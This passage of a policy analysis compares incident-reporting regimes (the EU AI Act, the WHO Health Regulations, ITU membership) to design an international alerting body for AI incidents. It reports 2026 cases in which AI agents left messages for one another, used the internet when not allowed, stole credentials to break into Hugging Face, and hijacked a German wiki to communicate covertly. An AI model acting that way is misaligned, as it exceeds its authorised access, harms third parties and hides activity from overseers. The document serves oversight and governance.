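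There are good reasons for the split. If a diagnostic tool fails in a Polish hospital, Polish inspectors are best placed to examine it. But a frontier model is much the same in every country, and if 27 authorities each asked its developer for the same logs, they would waste the time of the people trying to contain the incident. This is also a reason for a global system to have a single recipient.

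Article 73 does have one advantage for victims, because the first authority to hear about the incident is in the affected state and has its own citizens to protect. Under Article 55, the affected state depends on the developer or the AI Office deciding to inform its authorities.

### The Hugging Face incident as a reporting case

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how this works in practice. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

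- Late May: an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they were not allowed to. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant.
- 10–13 July: the agents found Hugging Face credentials and used them to get into the company's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on.
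- 19 July: OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement, having notified Hugging Face.

The victim discovered the attack first, and the developer took several more days to discover that it was the source. No reporting deadline could have shortened that delay, because the Code's reporting period had not yet begun.

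OpenAI also told the AI Office about its incident. The unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public heard of them. If that is right, the Commission knew of OpenAI's incident by 21 July at the latest, about a day after OpenAI made the connection and well within the Code's five-day limit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also says OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission is known to have published the report, so outsiders can't tell whether the first notice covered everything the Code requires or was just a phone call.

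By contrast, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had nothing to report under California's SB 53. A European regulator therefore had a stronger claim than OpenAI's home state to hear about an attack by one American company's agents on another American company.

The report to Brussels did little to help Hugging Face, which had already contained the attack but lacked contact with the developer, OpenAI. Its analysts first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. Once the two companies were in touch, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users and began investigating alongside it (OpenAI, 2026).

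An alerting body that accepted reports from victims might have connected the victim and the developer sooner. When Hugging Face saw a swarm of agents in its systems, the body could have asked every frontier developer whether it was running hacking tests that week. The EU has only a limited version of this. Signatories of the Code agree to watch media reports, research and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to tell users and other third parties about any channels for reporting them to the company or the AI Office.

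OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep quiet. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, so by coming forward OpenAI identified itself as the source of an intrusion that police might already be investigating. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that day that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a developer whose agents attacked a less friendly victim could not count on the same response.

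### Whether EU law required the report

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether OpenAI had to file anything with the AI Office, partly because the Act may not cover the model involved. According to OpenAI, the agents behind most of the attack ran on an internal research model that it never meant to release, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes at this stage. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the most consequential AI security incident to date probably fell outside the EU's reporting rules. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental break-out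 does not fit that definition well.

This argument is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, a second OpenAI model that took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that Sol was a released product available in Europe. OpenAI says agents running on Sol repeated one of the exploits and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. For the test, OpenAI had made Sol less likely to refuse hacking tasks, but that probably doesn't make it a separate, unreleased model. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, and its reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle.

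The attack also may not have been a "serious incident". The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them, but under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail where the two differ. A company could therefore argue that a breach counts only if it leads to one of the harms in the Act. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no tampering with its public models. It is unclear whether that access amounts to serious harm to property.

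*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Both claims seem right. Sol's role and OpenAI's promises under the Code make it more likely than not that OpenAI had a duty to report. But if the swarm had run entirely on the research model, OpenAI could have made a respectable case that the same attack on the same victim fell outside the AI Office's remit.

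Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents that arise before a model's release, and compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. An alerting body should not copy the EU's exemption, because developers test their models' most dangerous abilities before release, often with some safeguards off, and an attack on a hospital by AI agents does the same harm whether or not the product is on sale.

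### The German wiki and RubyGems

Two other incidents in 2026 show how much direct reporting depends on the company's judgement. In the first, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, then confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the company reported without undue delay.

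Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had *not* reported the wiki incident. Regnier's confirmation, which he gave on the record, seems the better evidence.

No part of the Act clearly required the wiki report. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) goes through the Act's definition of a serious incident and finds no death, no disrupted infrastructure, no serious damage to property and no published sign of a rights violation. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading would have looked bad for a company that had just promised to disclose more. The Code also makes it easier to report in doubtful cases by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this to European data-protection law, under which notifying the authorities of a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions,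 but warns that the principle has not yet been shown to hold for AI.

In the RubyGems case, by contrast, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that OpenAI had not submitted a formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software packages. A week earlier, on 11 September, independent security researchers had published evidence that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, in part by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that the company could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

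If the researchers are right, OpenAI reported agents chatting on an abandoned wiki but not agents probing RubyGems, which is shared software infrastructure, whereas on OpenAI's account it had no serious incident to report. The AI Office cannot easily tell who is right, because the logs needed to settle the matter belong to OpenAI. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incidents" narrowly, which would explain why it did not report the RubyGems activity but not why it reported the wiki. It seems at least as likely that OpenAI had no settled threshold for reporting. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, looked for an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents and found no information about one. OpenAI did not announce a framework for faster reporting of misaligned behaviour until 16 September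 2026, days after the RubyGems revelations.

At worst, RubyGems may have been what the Code calls a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Companies that sign the Code must consider near misses when they reassess their models' risks. They don't have to report one on its own, although a report on a serious incident should mention near misses that seem connected to it. So the company could comply fully and learn from the event internally without telling the operator of the targeted system.

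People outside both OpenAI and the AI Office brought the two cases to light, months after the events. Direct reporting prevents the home government from blocking an alert, but the company can still fail to notice the incident, misjudge it, or keep quiet in the hope that nobody else finds out.

### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has at least followed up on what it received. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and one of Anthropic's models gaining unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

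Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the two companies. She said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

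By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's official position was that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. More than four months after OpenAI's public disclosure, it was also still trying to establish whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

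The research exemption complicates these inquiries too, because some lawyers think it puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources suggested another ground for action, that the incidents might show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. A formal investigation could settle how far the Act applies inside developers' laboratories, which would help anyone designing an alert system.

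This pace is too slow for emergencies, but these are regulatory inquiries, and a regulator that may impose a large fine has to be careful about facts and procedure. An alerting body would have to decide on a weekend, with much less evidence. It would probably do better to leave punishment to someone else, partly because a company worried about a fine will have its lawyers read the alert before sending it.

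### What the EU can do that a global body could not

American companies report to Brussels largely because they want to do business in Europe. The EU has made reporting a condition of offering the most capable models there, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market if its developer breaks the rules. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As The Next Web notes, the Commission can fine developers for giving it incomplete answers as well as for breaching the main rules.

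A global alerting body would probably have none of these powers, since it could not close a market or pass a law. Governments could give it some force by requiring their own companies to report to it. Direct reporting would then still need the home government's cooperation, but when the law is written rather than during an incident. The United States would have to agree before most of the leading developers were covered, and the White House's hostility to global governance of AI makes that unlikely for now.

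The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made to the Commission in July are only weak evidence that companies would report to an organisation that could never penalise them, particularly about an incident they thought they could keep secret. The Commission could not yet fine the two companies, but they knew it would have that power within days, and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack was about to make the matter public anyway.

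### What companies send to the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, is a useful comparison because it has no power over AI companies. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. They submit these reports directly to the OECD rather than through their governments, and the OECD publishes them.

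At the launch, thirteen companies had pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twenty organisations submitted answers in the first round. American companies are therefore willing to report directly to an international organisation, at least when the reports are voluntary and the companies control what they contain.

In these submissions, a company describes its usual practices, such as how it identifies risks, protects its models and manages incidents, rather than reporting an emergency. It has months to prepare, updates its answers about once a year and has an incentive to present itself well. The OECD relies on what companies write and does not audit their systems. The developer in the invented case might have told the OECD in the spring that it had an excellent incident-response team. But when its agents entered a hospital on a Saturday night, it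 would have had no OECD form for reporting this, and the OECD has no duty officer to read such a report.

The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from news coverage and so records them only after journalists have written about them. The OECD has also developed a common reporting framework that sets out what an incident report should contain. In announcing its guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission said it had sought to align the guidance with both the Monitor and the framework. Shared definitions would help an alerting body compare reports from different countries.

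## How the World Health Organization uses reports from non-state sources

Unlike the OECD, the World Health Organization (WHO) has staff on duty at night. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how WHO teams in Geneva and six regional offices look for signs of outbreaks every day of the year, with an analyst covering nights and weekends. A treaty, the International Health Regulations, sets out what WHO must do with each warning. The rules for warnings from governments are very different from those for warnings from anyone else.

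WHO has acted on tips from doctors, journalists and laboratories for decades. This is a precedent for having AI companies report directly to an international organisation, though a narrower one than it sounds.

### SARS and the old rules

The first International Health Regulations date from 1969. They initially covered six diseases, but amendments in 1973 and 1981 reduced the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional arm in the Americas. So when an unknown pneumonia began to spread in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002, the Regulations did not require China to report it.

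Late that month, a Canadian system that scans the world's news media picked up Chinese reports of an outbreak in Guangdong. WHO asked China about it in December and received a reassuring answer about influenza. On 10 February 2003, ProMED, an email network where health specialists share news of outbreaks, published a question from an American doctor who had heard of deaths and closed hospitals in the provincial capital. WHO's Beijing office received a similar email the same day. The next day, China's health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths.

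The timing suggests that the rumours prompted the ministry to report, though it may have been about to do so anyway. When it reported, the outbreak was nearly three months old. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. The disease, which WHO named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774.

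The reform of the Regulations began before SARS. WHO's member states had asked for a revision in 1995, and WHO had been following up unofficial reports since 1997. SARS probably persuaded governments to accept the part of the reform that weakened their control over information. In May 2003 they asked WHO to take unofficial reports into account, and in 2005 they wrote this into the revised Regulations, which took effect in June 2007. The early efforts were modest. *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region* describes how that region's office used Japanese money in 2004 to pay for one "rumour surveillance officer", who read the media every day.

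### What governments must report

The revised Regulations apply to any event that might become a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever its cause. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event on its territory, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. The government considers whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of the answers are yes, Article 6 gives the government another 24 hours to notify WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, a national contact point that WHO can reach at any hour.

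This is home-state routing with a duty to pass the warning on, which the American and Chinese rules on AI incidents lack.

Under Article 8, a government that doesn't yet know enough to complete its assessment should still keep WHO advised. Under Article 9(2), a government that learns of a danger outside its territory must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours if infected people, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods have crossed a border. A state at risk therefore doesn't have to wait for a report from the state where the outbreak began. In the invented case, a similar rule would let country B report the attack on its hospitals whether or not country A, the developer's home state, had reported it.

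Different countries can hold different parts of the information about an outbreak. In May 2026, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, thanked the United Kingdom for notifying WHO of a hantavirus outbreak among a ship's passengers and crew. A laboratory in Johannesburg had been the first to confirm the virus, according to a briefing by the People's Health Movement, an advocacy network (PHM (2026)).

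### What WHO must do with an unofficial report

Article 9(1) covers everyone who isn't a government. In the current text, WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, WHO "may take into account" reports from sources other than official notifications and consultations. The word "may" matters, because it means that a doctor or a company can send WHO a report but has no right to an inquiry, or even to a reply. If WHO does take up the report, it follows these steps:

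1. It assesses the report according to established epidemiological principles.
2. It informs the state where the event is supposedly happening and asks for verification. It must do this before it acts on the report.
3. The state replies, or at least acknowledges the request, within 24 hours. In the same 24 hours it must send whatever information it has on the event.
4. WHO offers to help assess the danger, which can include sending international experts.
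5. If the state turns down the offer and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the first state's views into account.

The Regulations set these deadlines for warnings:

| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| State where the event occurs | Assess an urgent event | 48 hours |
| State where the event occurs | Notify WHO if the event meets the criteria | 24 hours after the assessment |
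| Any other state | Tell WHO about a danger abroad that is crossing borders | 24 hours after receiving evidence, as far as practicable |
| State that receives a verification request | Acknowledge it and send available information | 24 hours |
| WHO and the state where the event occurs | Agree on whether it is an international emergency | 48 hours, after which WHO's director-general decides with advice from an expert committee |
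| WHO | Pass necessary information to all states | "As soon as possible" |

All the firm deadlines for handling a warning apply to governments. WHO has no deadline for reading an unofficial report or asking about it, and the Regulations do not specify how long WHO must wait for an answer before it may take further action. They also impose no penalty on a state that replies late.

The Regulations define *verification* narrowly, as a state's own confirmation of the status of an event on its territory, so a doctor with a positive laboratory test cannot "verify" an outbreak. In practice, WHO has more flexibility. As Hamblion and colleagues explain, it has staff in 147 countries, territories and areas, and it can check a report with them, with other UN agencies or with partner organisations. It can also report on an event while the government's answer is still pending.

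### Whether the state can block the warning

The state concerned can slow WHO down, but it has no formal veto. WHO must try to get verification and must consult the state about its plan to share information, but it does not have to obtain either verification or the state's consent.

The Regulations protect what governments report more than what anyone else reports. WHO generally needs a government's consent to pass its notification on to other states unless one of these conditions is met: WHO has declared an international emergency, WHO has confirmed international spread, control measures are unlikely to work or the state cannot carry them out, or the danger calls for immediate controls on travel or trade. These limits do not apply to unofficial reports under Article 9(1). A government that notifies WHO promptly therefore gets more control over the information than one that leaves a journalist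 to break the news. This seems a sensible incentive that the designers of an AI alerting body could copy.

The director-general decides whether to declare an emergency. In May 2026 Tedros declared one over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda two days before the expert committee met. He told member states that no director-general had done this before (PHM).

### Protecting the source

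WHO must make the information it receives available to states, and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". The Regulations don't define that phrase.

Confidentiality would give a source only limited protection. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about a new illness that looked like SARS. Police reprimanded him a few days later for spreading rumours. WHO had no part in exposing him, and none of its rules could have protected him from the local police.

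An AI company that reported its own runaway agents would get even less from anonymity, because the agents' traffic and the rented machines would soon identify it. Its main worry would be that a prosecutor or plaintiff might use the alert against it, which Article 9 does not cover. An employee who secretly reported the agents might badly need anonymity.

### How unofficial reports reach WHO

ProMED is the best-known informal channel. It began in 1994 as an email list, and its specialist moderators review and comment on messages before publishing them. *International Epidemic Intelligence at the Institut de Veille Sanitaire, France* describes how the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, the Canadian media scanner that picked up the Guangdong reports, worked in 2006. Its software collected news around the clock in seven languages and filtered it for relevance, and people then interpreted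 the results.

Since 2017 WHO has developed a much larger system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). It gathers material from online news, social media, government websites, blogs and expert groups, and uses language-processing software to find items worth reading. More than 110 member states and about 30 organisations and networks also use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. WHO officially launched a second version, which uses more AI, in October 2025.

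WHO also keeps dedicated email accounts for partners and its own field staff, who might send in a charity's report from a remote district. WHO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health share a warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people. The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which links technical institutions, is another source.

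Almost none of the information WHO scans turns out to matter. In an average month, according to PAHO (2023), WHO staff scanned 60,000 pieces of information, found 1,000 relevant signals, highlighted 40 of them and identified 35 new events. Ten of those events led to a posting on the secure website where WHO informs governments, and five to a public notice. The volume has since grown, although WHO may now count differently. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) reports that in one week of June 2026 staff scanned about 666,000 raw signals and highlighted 36 signals or events.

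An AI alerting body that accepted reports from anyone would need similar filters and staff to run them. A channel reserved for frontier developers and large cloud providers would cost far less to run, because there are few such companies and the body would know who they were.

Hamblion and colleagues illustrate the sorting with an invented outbreak. An analyst in Geneva finds a news article about unexplained deaths, with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea, in the north of country X. The symptoms suggest cholera, but cholera is rare in that area and the death rate is high. The analyst compares the article with other reports and past trends, talks to WHO's cholera specialists and sends the question through the regional office to the country office. The next day the country office confirms the outbreak with the health ministry, and the government also notifies WHO. A deeper risk assessment takes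 another two or three days, during which WHO decides to inform all governments.

The system should work this way when everyone cooperates. A few days is quick for cholera, but the agents in the hypothetical AI case could reach many more hospitals in that time.

### How many warnings start outside governments

A popular figure is that about two-thirds of outbreaks first come to WHO's attention through informal sources. Whether it is right depends on what counts as a source and when:

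- An analysis by WHO staff from 2001, which Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, cite, put the informal share at 65% of the outbreaks that WHO recognised.
- Mondor and colleagues themselves looked at who first told the *public* about 266 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. Nongovernmental sources did so in 39% of cases.
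- WHO (2022) lists "WHO" as the first source for 66% of 5,013 confirmed events worldwide from 2001 to 2020, and governments for the other 34%.
- In the Americas, from July 2019 to June 2020, national authorities were the first source for 59% of 74 events and the media for 26%, according to PAHO (2020).

The third figure doesn't confirm the first, because WHO's category includes its own country offices, which in Africa act as go-betweens for health ministries and the regional office. Some of the events credited to WHO must have first been reported by a government. The role of governments also varied widely by region. In 2020, they were the first source for 82% of confirmed events in Europe and 74% in the Americas, but only 19% in Africa, though that year was unusual because COVID-19 made up more than half of all confirmed events.

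A report that reaches WHO through the media may still have an official origin. *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza* traced news stories about bird flu to their origins and found that national or local veterinary authorities were 80% of the primary sources. Much of what WHO gains from scanning the news is therefore early notice of events that a local official has already announced but the national government has not yet reported to WHO.

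Unofficial channels provide roughly a fifth to two-thirds of first warnings, though the upper figure is inflated by the definitions used. Even so, without these channels WHO might have learned about many outbreaks later, or not at all. The share could be lower for AI incidents, because local reporters can visit a crowded hospital ward but can't inspect a developer's private logs.

### Whether unofficial reports arrive sooner

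*Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* lists several causes of delay in official reporting, including fear of losing trade and tourism, the need for clearance at several levels of government, and general caution. All of these except the fear of losing tourism would probably also delay reports from an AI company's home government.

The evidence on delays is weaker than the reasoning. Mondor and colleagues started with 398 outbreaks from WHO's public Disease Outbreak News and used the ProMED archive to find who had first made each one public. For the 266 with usable dates, they measured the time from the outbreak's estimated start to that first public report.

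| Period | Governments reported first (median days) | Others reported first (median days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2009 | 33 | 23 |
| Before SARS | 39.5 | 29 |
| After SARS | 29 | 21.5 |

The ten-day difference over the whole period could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). After adjusting for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS, nongovernmental reports were about 5% faster, but the plausible range ran from 23% faster to 18% slower. Mondor and colleagues attribute the uncertain result to the small sample and believe the advantage is real. They may be right, since unofficial sources had the lower median in every region, but the study doesn't establish this.

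It also can't show how much time an unofficial report saves in a particular outbreak, because it compares outbreaks that governments announced first with different outbreaks that someone else announced first. The two groups may differ in severity or in how easy they were to spot. The sample includes only outbreaks that WHO chose to publish, so it contains no false alarms.

The clearest result is that governments' reporting delays fell by about 6% a year over the period, a statistically significant decline. Perhaps officials reported sooner because they expected ProMED to publish anyway, but better laboratories and electronic records could also explain the decline, and Mondor and colleagues couldn't separate these causes. If competition from outsiders does make officials faster, an AI alerting body that accepts direct reports would also speed up reporting through home governments.

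### How governments answer WHO's questions

The usefulness of an unofficial report depends on the inquiry that follows. In the Americas in 2020, WHO asked governments to verify 42 events. It received 26 replies within 24 hours, eight in the next 24 hours and four later. Four governments never replied. In Europe, 15 of 17 replies arrived within a day. WHO suspects that the urgency of the pandemic made governments reply faster than usual.

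The more recent global record is no better. In 2025, WHO sent 255 verification requests and governments answered 61% of them within 24 hours, according to WHO reports cited in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Ramakrishnan complains that the reports don't explain what happened to the other hundred or so requests or why the answers were late. A legal deadline that states miss about four times in ten is still better than no deadline, but an alerting body shouldn't assume in its timetable that governments will meet it.

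WHO does need to ask governments to verify reports before it issues warnings. Of the 7,321 events that it recorded between 2001 and 2020, 22% turned out to involve no outbreak or no international risk, and another 5% could not be verified. All of these events had already passed a first round of filtering. If WHO had immediately warned every government about each event, governments might have begun to ignore its warnings.

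### The first days of COVID-19

COVID-19 was the hardest test of the revised Regulations. On 30 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan sent hospitals internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked online within hours, and ProMED published an item about them later that day, US time. On 31 December, WHO's office in China found a public statement on the commission's website, and EIOS detected the ProMED item. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, emailed WHO to ask about the cases.

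WHO asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and asked again the next day. Chinese officials sent information on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. WHO posted its first alert to governments on 5 January (PAHO), six days after the leak.

China took nearly three months to give WHO any figures on SARS. The new rules and the informal networks explain some of the improvement since then, but the Wuhan commission's own statement, which was an official source, also helped.

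The unofficial reports could not show whether the virus spread easily between people, which was what WHO most needed to know. Chinese hospitals and health authorities had the patient records. On 14 January WHO was still repeating a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission, and China did not confirm it until 20 January. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. ProMED could raise the question on the first night, but neither ProMED nor WHO could make China answer fully.

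One unofficial source did provide essential data. On 11 January, a team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the virus's genome through an Australian colleague without waiting for official permission, which allowed laboratories abroad to start designing tests and vaccines. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". Zhang's team is a closer parallel to an AI developer than ProMED is, because it had the technical data and not just a rumour. Its experience shows that direct disclosure can help other countries respond, but that the person who discloses may suffer for it.

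### The 2024 amendments

COVID-19 led governments to revise the Regulations again. In 2021 an independent panel under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, recommended that WHO should be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without any government's prior approval.

The governments agreed to much less. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) marks every change to the text. If a state turns down WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO now "should", rather than "may", share its information with other states. Governments that are unsure whether an event qualifies also now "should", rather than "may", keep WHO informed. WHO must still consult the state concerned before it acts on an unofficial report, and the 24-hour deadlines are unchanged.

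After a pandemic that killed millions of people, governments changed the wording only from "may" to "should". That is a reason to doubt that an AI disaster would persuade them to give up control over alerts.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries. Ramakrishnan reports that eleven states rejected them and two entered reservations. The amended text covers 182 of 196 states, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Four states that had refused an earlier set of amendments in 2022 had until March 2026 to decide on the new ones, with a starting date of September 2026.

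### The American departure

The United States was among the countries that rejected the amendments. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced the rejection in July 2025, arguing that the changes would give WHO undue influence over American health policy. President Trump had already begun withdrawing the country from WHO in January 2025, with effect from January 2026 (Ahmad, *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump’s Decision*, 2025). In October 2026 the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed a UN declaration on pandemics that 153 countries supported (Arete News, *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen*, 2026).

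It is less clear whether the older Regulations still bind the United States. A state can be party to the Regulations without being a member of WHO, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are. But even if they do still bind the United States, a government that has left WHO may be slow to answer its messages.

The US departure is bad news for any AI alerting body, which would need American support. But the United States' complaint in 2025 was much broader than an objection to unofficial reports. It had accepted the revised Regulations, including Article 9, and had been bound by them for almost two decades.

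Unofficial reports also don't depend on a country's membership in WHO, as official ones do. WHO's analysts can still read American newspapers, and American doctors can still email them, but WHO has lost a dependable partner to confirm what they find. Similarly, if the United States did not participate in an AI alerting body, researchers, victims and perhaps some companies could still send it alerts about American systems, but it could not count on the US government to verify them.

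### Observers and companies that report on themselves

The WHO precedent supports letting a non-state source start an international inquiry without its government's permission, but not giving that source the same standing as a state. A government's notification triggers legal duties and comes with protections against disclosure, whereas WHO is free to ignore an email from a laboratory.

If an AI treaty copied Article 9 word for word, the developer in the invented case could send its alert directly to the international body on Saturday night, but the body would not have to reply. Before acting on the alert, the body would have to ask a government whether it was true, which would be close to routing the report through the home state. For the channel to be much use in an emergency, companies would need at least a guarantee that the body would acknowledge their alerts.

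The other difference is who sends the reports. Most of WHO's unofficial sources are observers, whereas an AI developer would be reporting on itself. The American doctor who wrote to ProMED in 2003, for example, had heard about other people's hospitals, had no liability for the outbreak and knew very little about it. The nearest equivalent in public health to a developer's report is a laboratory reporting that a virus has escaped from its own building. Such a report would be valuable, and WHO could accept it under Article 9, but we can learn little from ProMED's record about how often laboratories would send one or how honest they would be. An alerting body would need its own ways to check what companies tell it.

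Article 9 fits others in AI much better. The outside researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki were observers in the WHO's sense, as were those who published the RubyGems evidence. Hugging Face was also an observer in July, when it could see the attack but not who was behind it. An alerting body with the WHO's powers could have taken the RubyGems findings to the US government in September and asked for an answer within 24 hours.

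The AI version would also have to settle which government to ask. WHO asks the state where an outbreak is happening, but the invented AI case involves four states. If the treaty treated A, the developer's home state, as the state concerned, A could delay every inquiry. B can confirm within hours that someone has broken into its hospitals, and it has good reason to answer quickly. Letting the alerting body act on confirmation from any of the four states would keep WHO's principle of asking a government first and remove much of the home state's power to stall.

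## What companies may do as members of the International Telecommunication Union

Unlike WHO, which treats companies as outsiders whose messages it may ignore, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) admits them as members. ITU is the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, satellite orbits and telecommunication standards. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society groups, according to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). Membership lets a company take part in technical discussions but doesn't let it start an official procedure between states, so ITU is a weaker model for an alerting body that deals directly with AI companies than it may first appear.

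### The home state approves the application

A company usually joins ITU as a *Sector Member*, in one or more of its three sectors, which deal with radio, standards and development. Article 19 of the ITU Convention, a treaty that supplements the organisation's Constitution, opens membership to telecommunication operators, scientific and industrial organisations, financial and development institutions, and other entities that deal with telecommunication matters. A frontier developer or a cloud provider could probably qualify under the last category, which is broad.

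A company can join only with its home government's approval, though. ITU's *Your Gateway to Shaping the Future of Global Radio Spectrum Management* explains that the national administration of the country where the company is based reviews the application, and that ITU sends an invoice only after the administration agrees. Membership begins when the company pays.

Under the Convention rules reproduced in ITU's *Terms & Conditions*, a company may apply directly to the Secretary-General only if its government has told ITU that companies under its authority may do so. A company needs its state's consent whether or not it applies directly, but a government that gives this notice consents once for all companies under its authority instead of case by case.

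The Convention also lets a state that approved a company's membership end it with six months' notice, so a company that embarrasses its government could lose its place. Similarly, ECNL (2025), a non-profit that works on the law governing civic organisations, warns that civil society groups critical of their government already run a high risk of rejection when they apply.

Membership fees are a much smaller obstacle, because they are trivial for a frontier developer. ITU charges a Sector Member 31,800 Swiss francs a year in the radio or standards sector and 7,950 in the development sector, with lower rates for some applicants. A company can also join a single study group as an Associate, for 10,600 francs in the radio or standards sector.

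### What members do, and what only states may do

Most of ITU's technical work happens in study groups, where specialists draft standards and recommendations. According to ITU's *Participation*, Sector Members can take part in all of their sector's work, while Associates are limited to one study group. In a study group, a company's engineers can submit proposals, argue for them and help write the final text. Under the ITU Constitution, companies may also take part in adopting the sector's recommendations and provide people to chair meetings.

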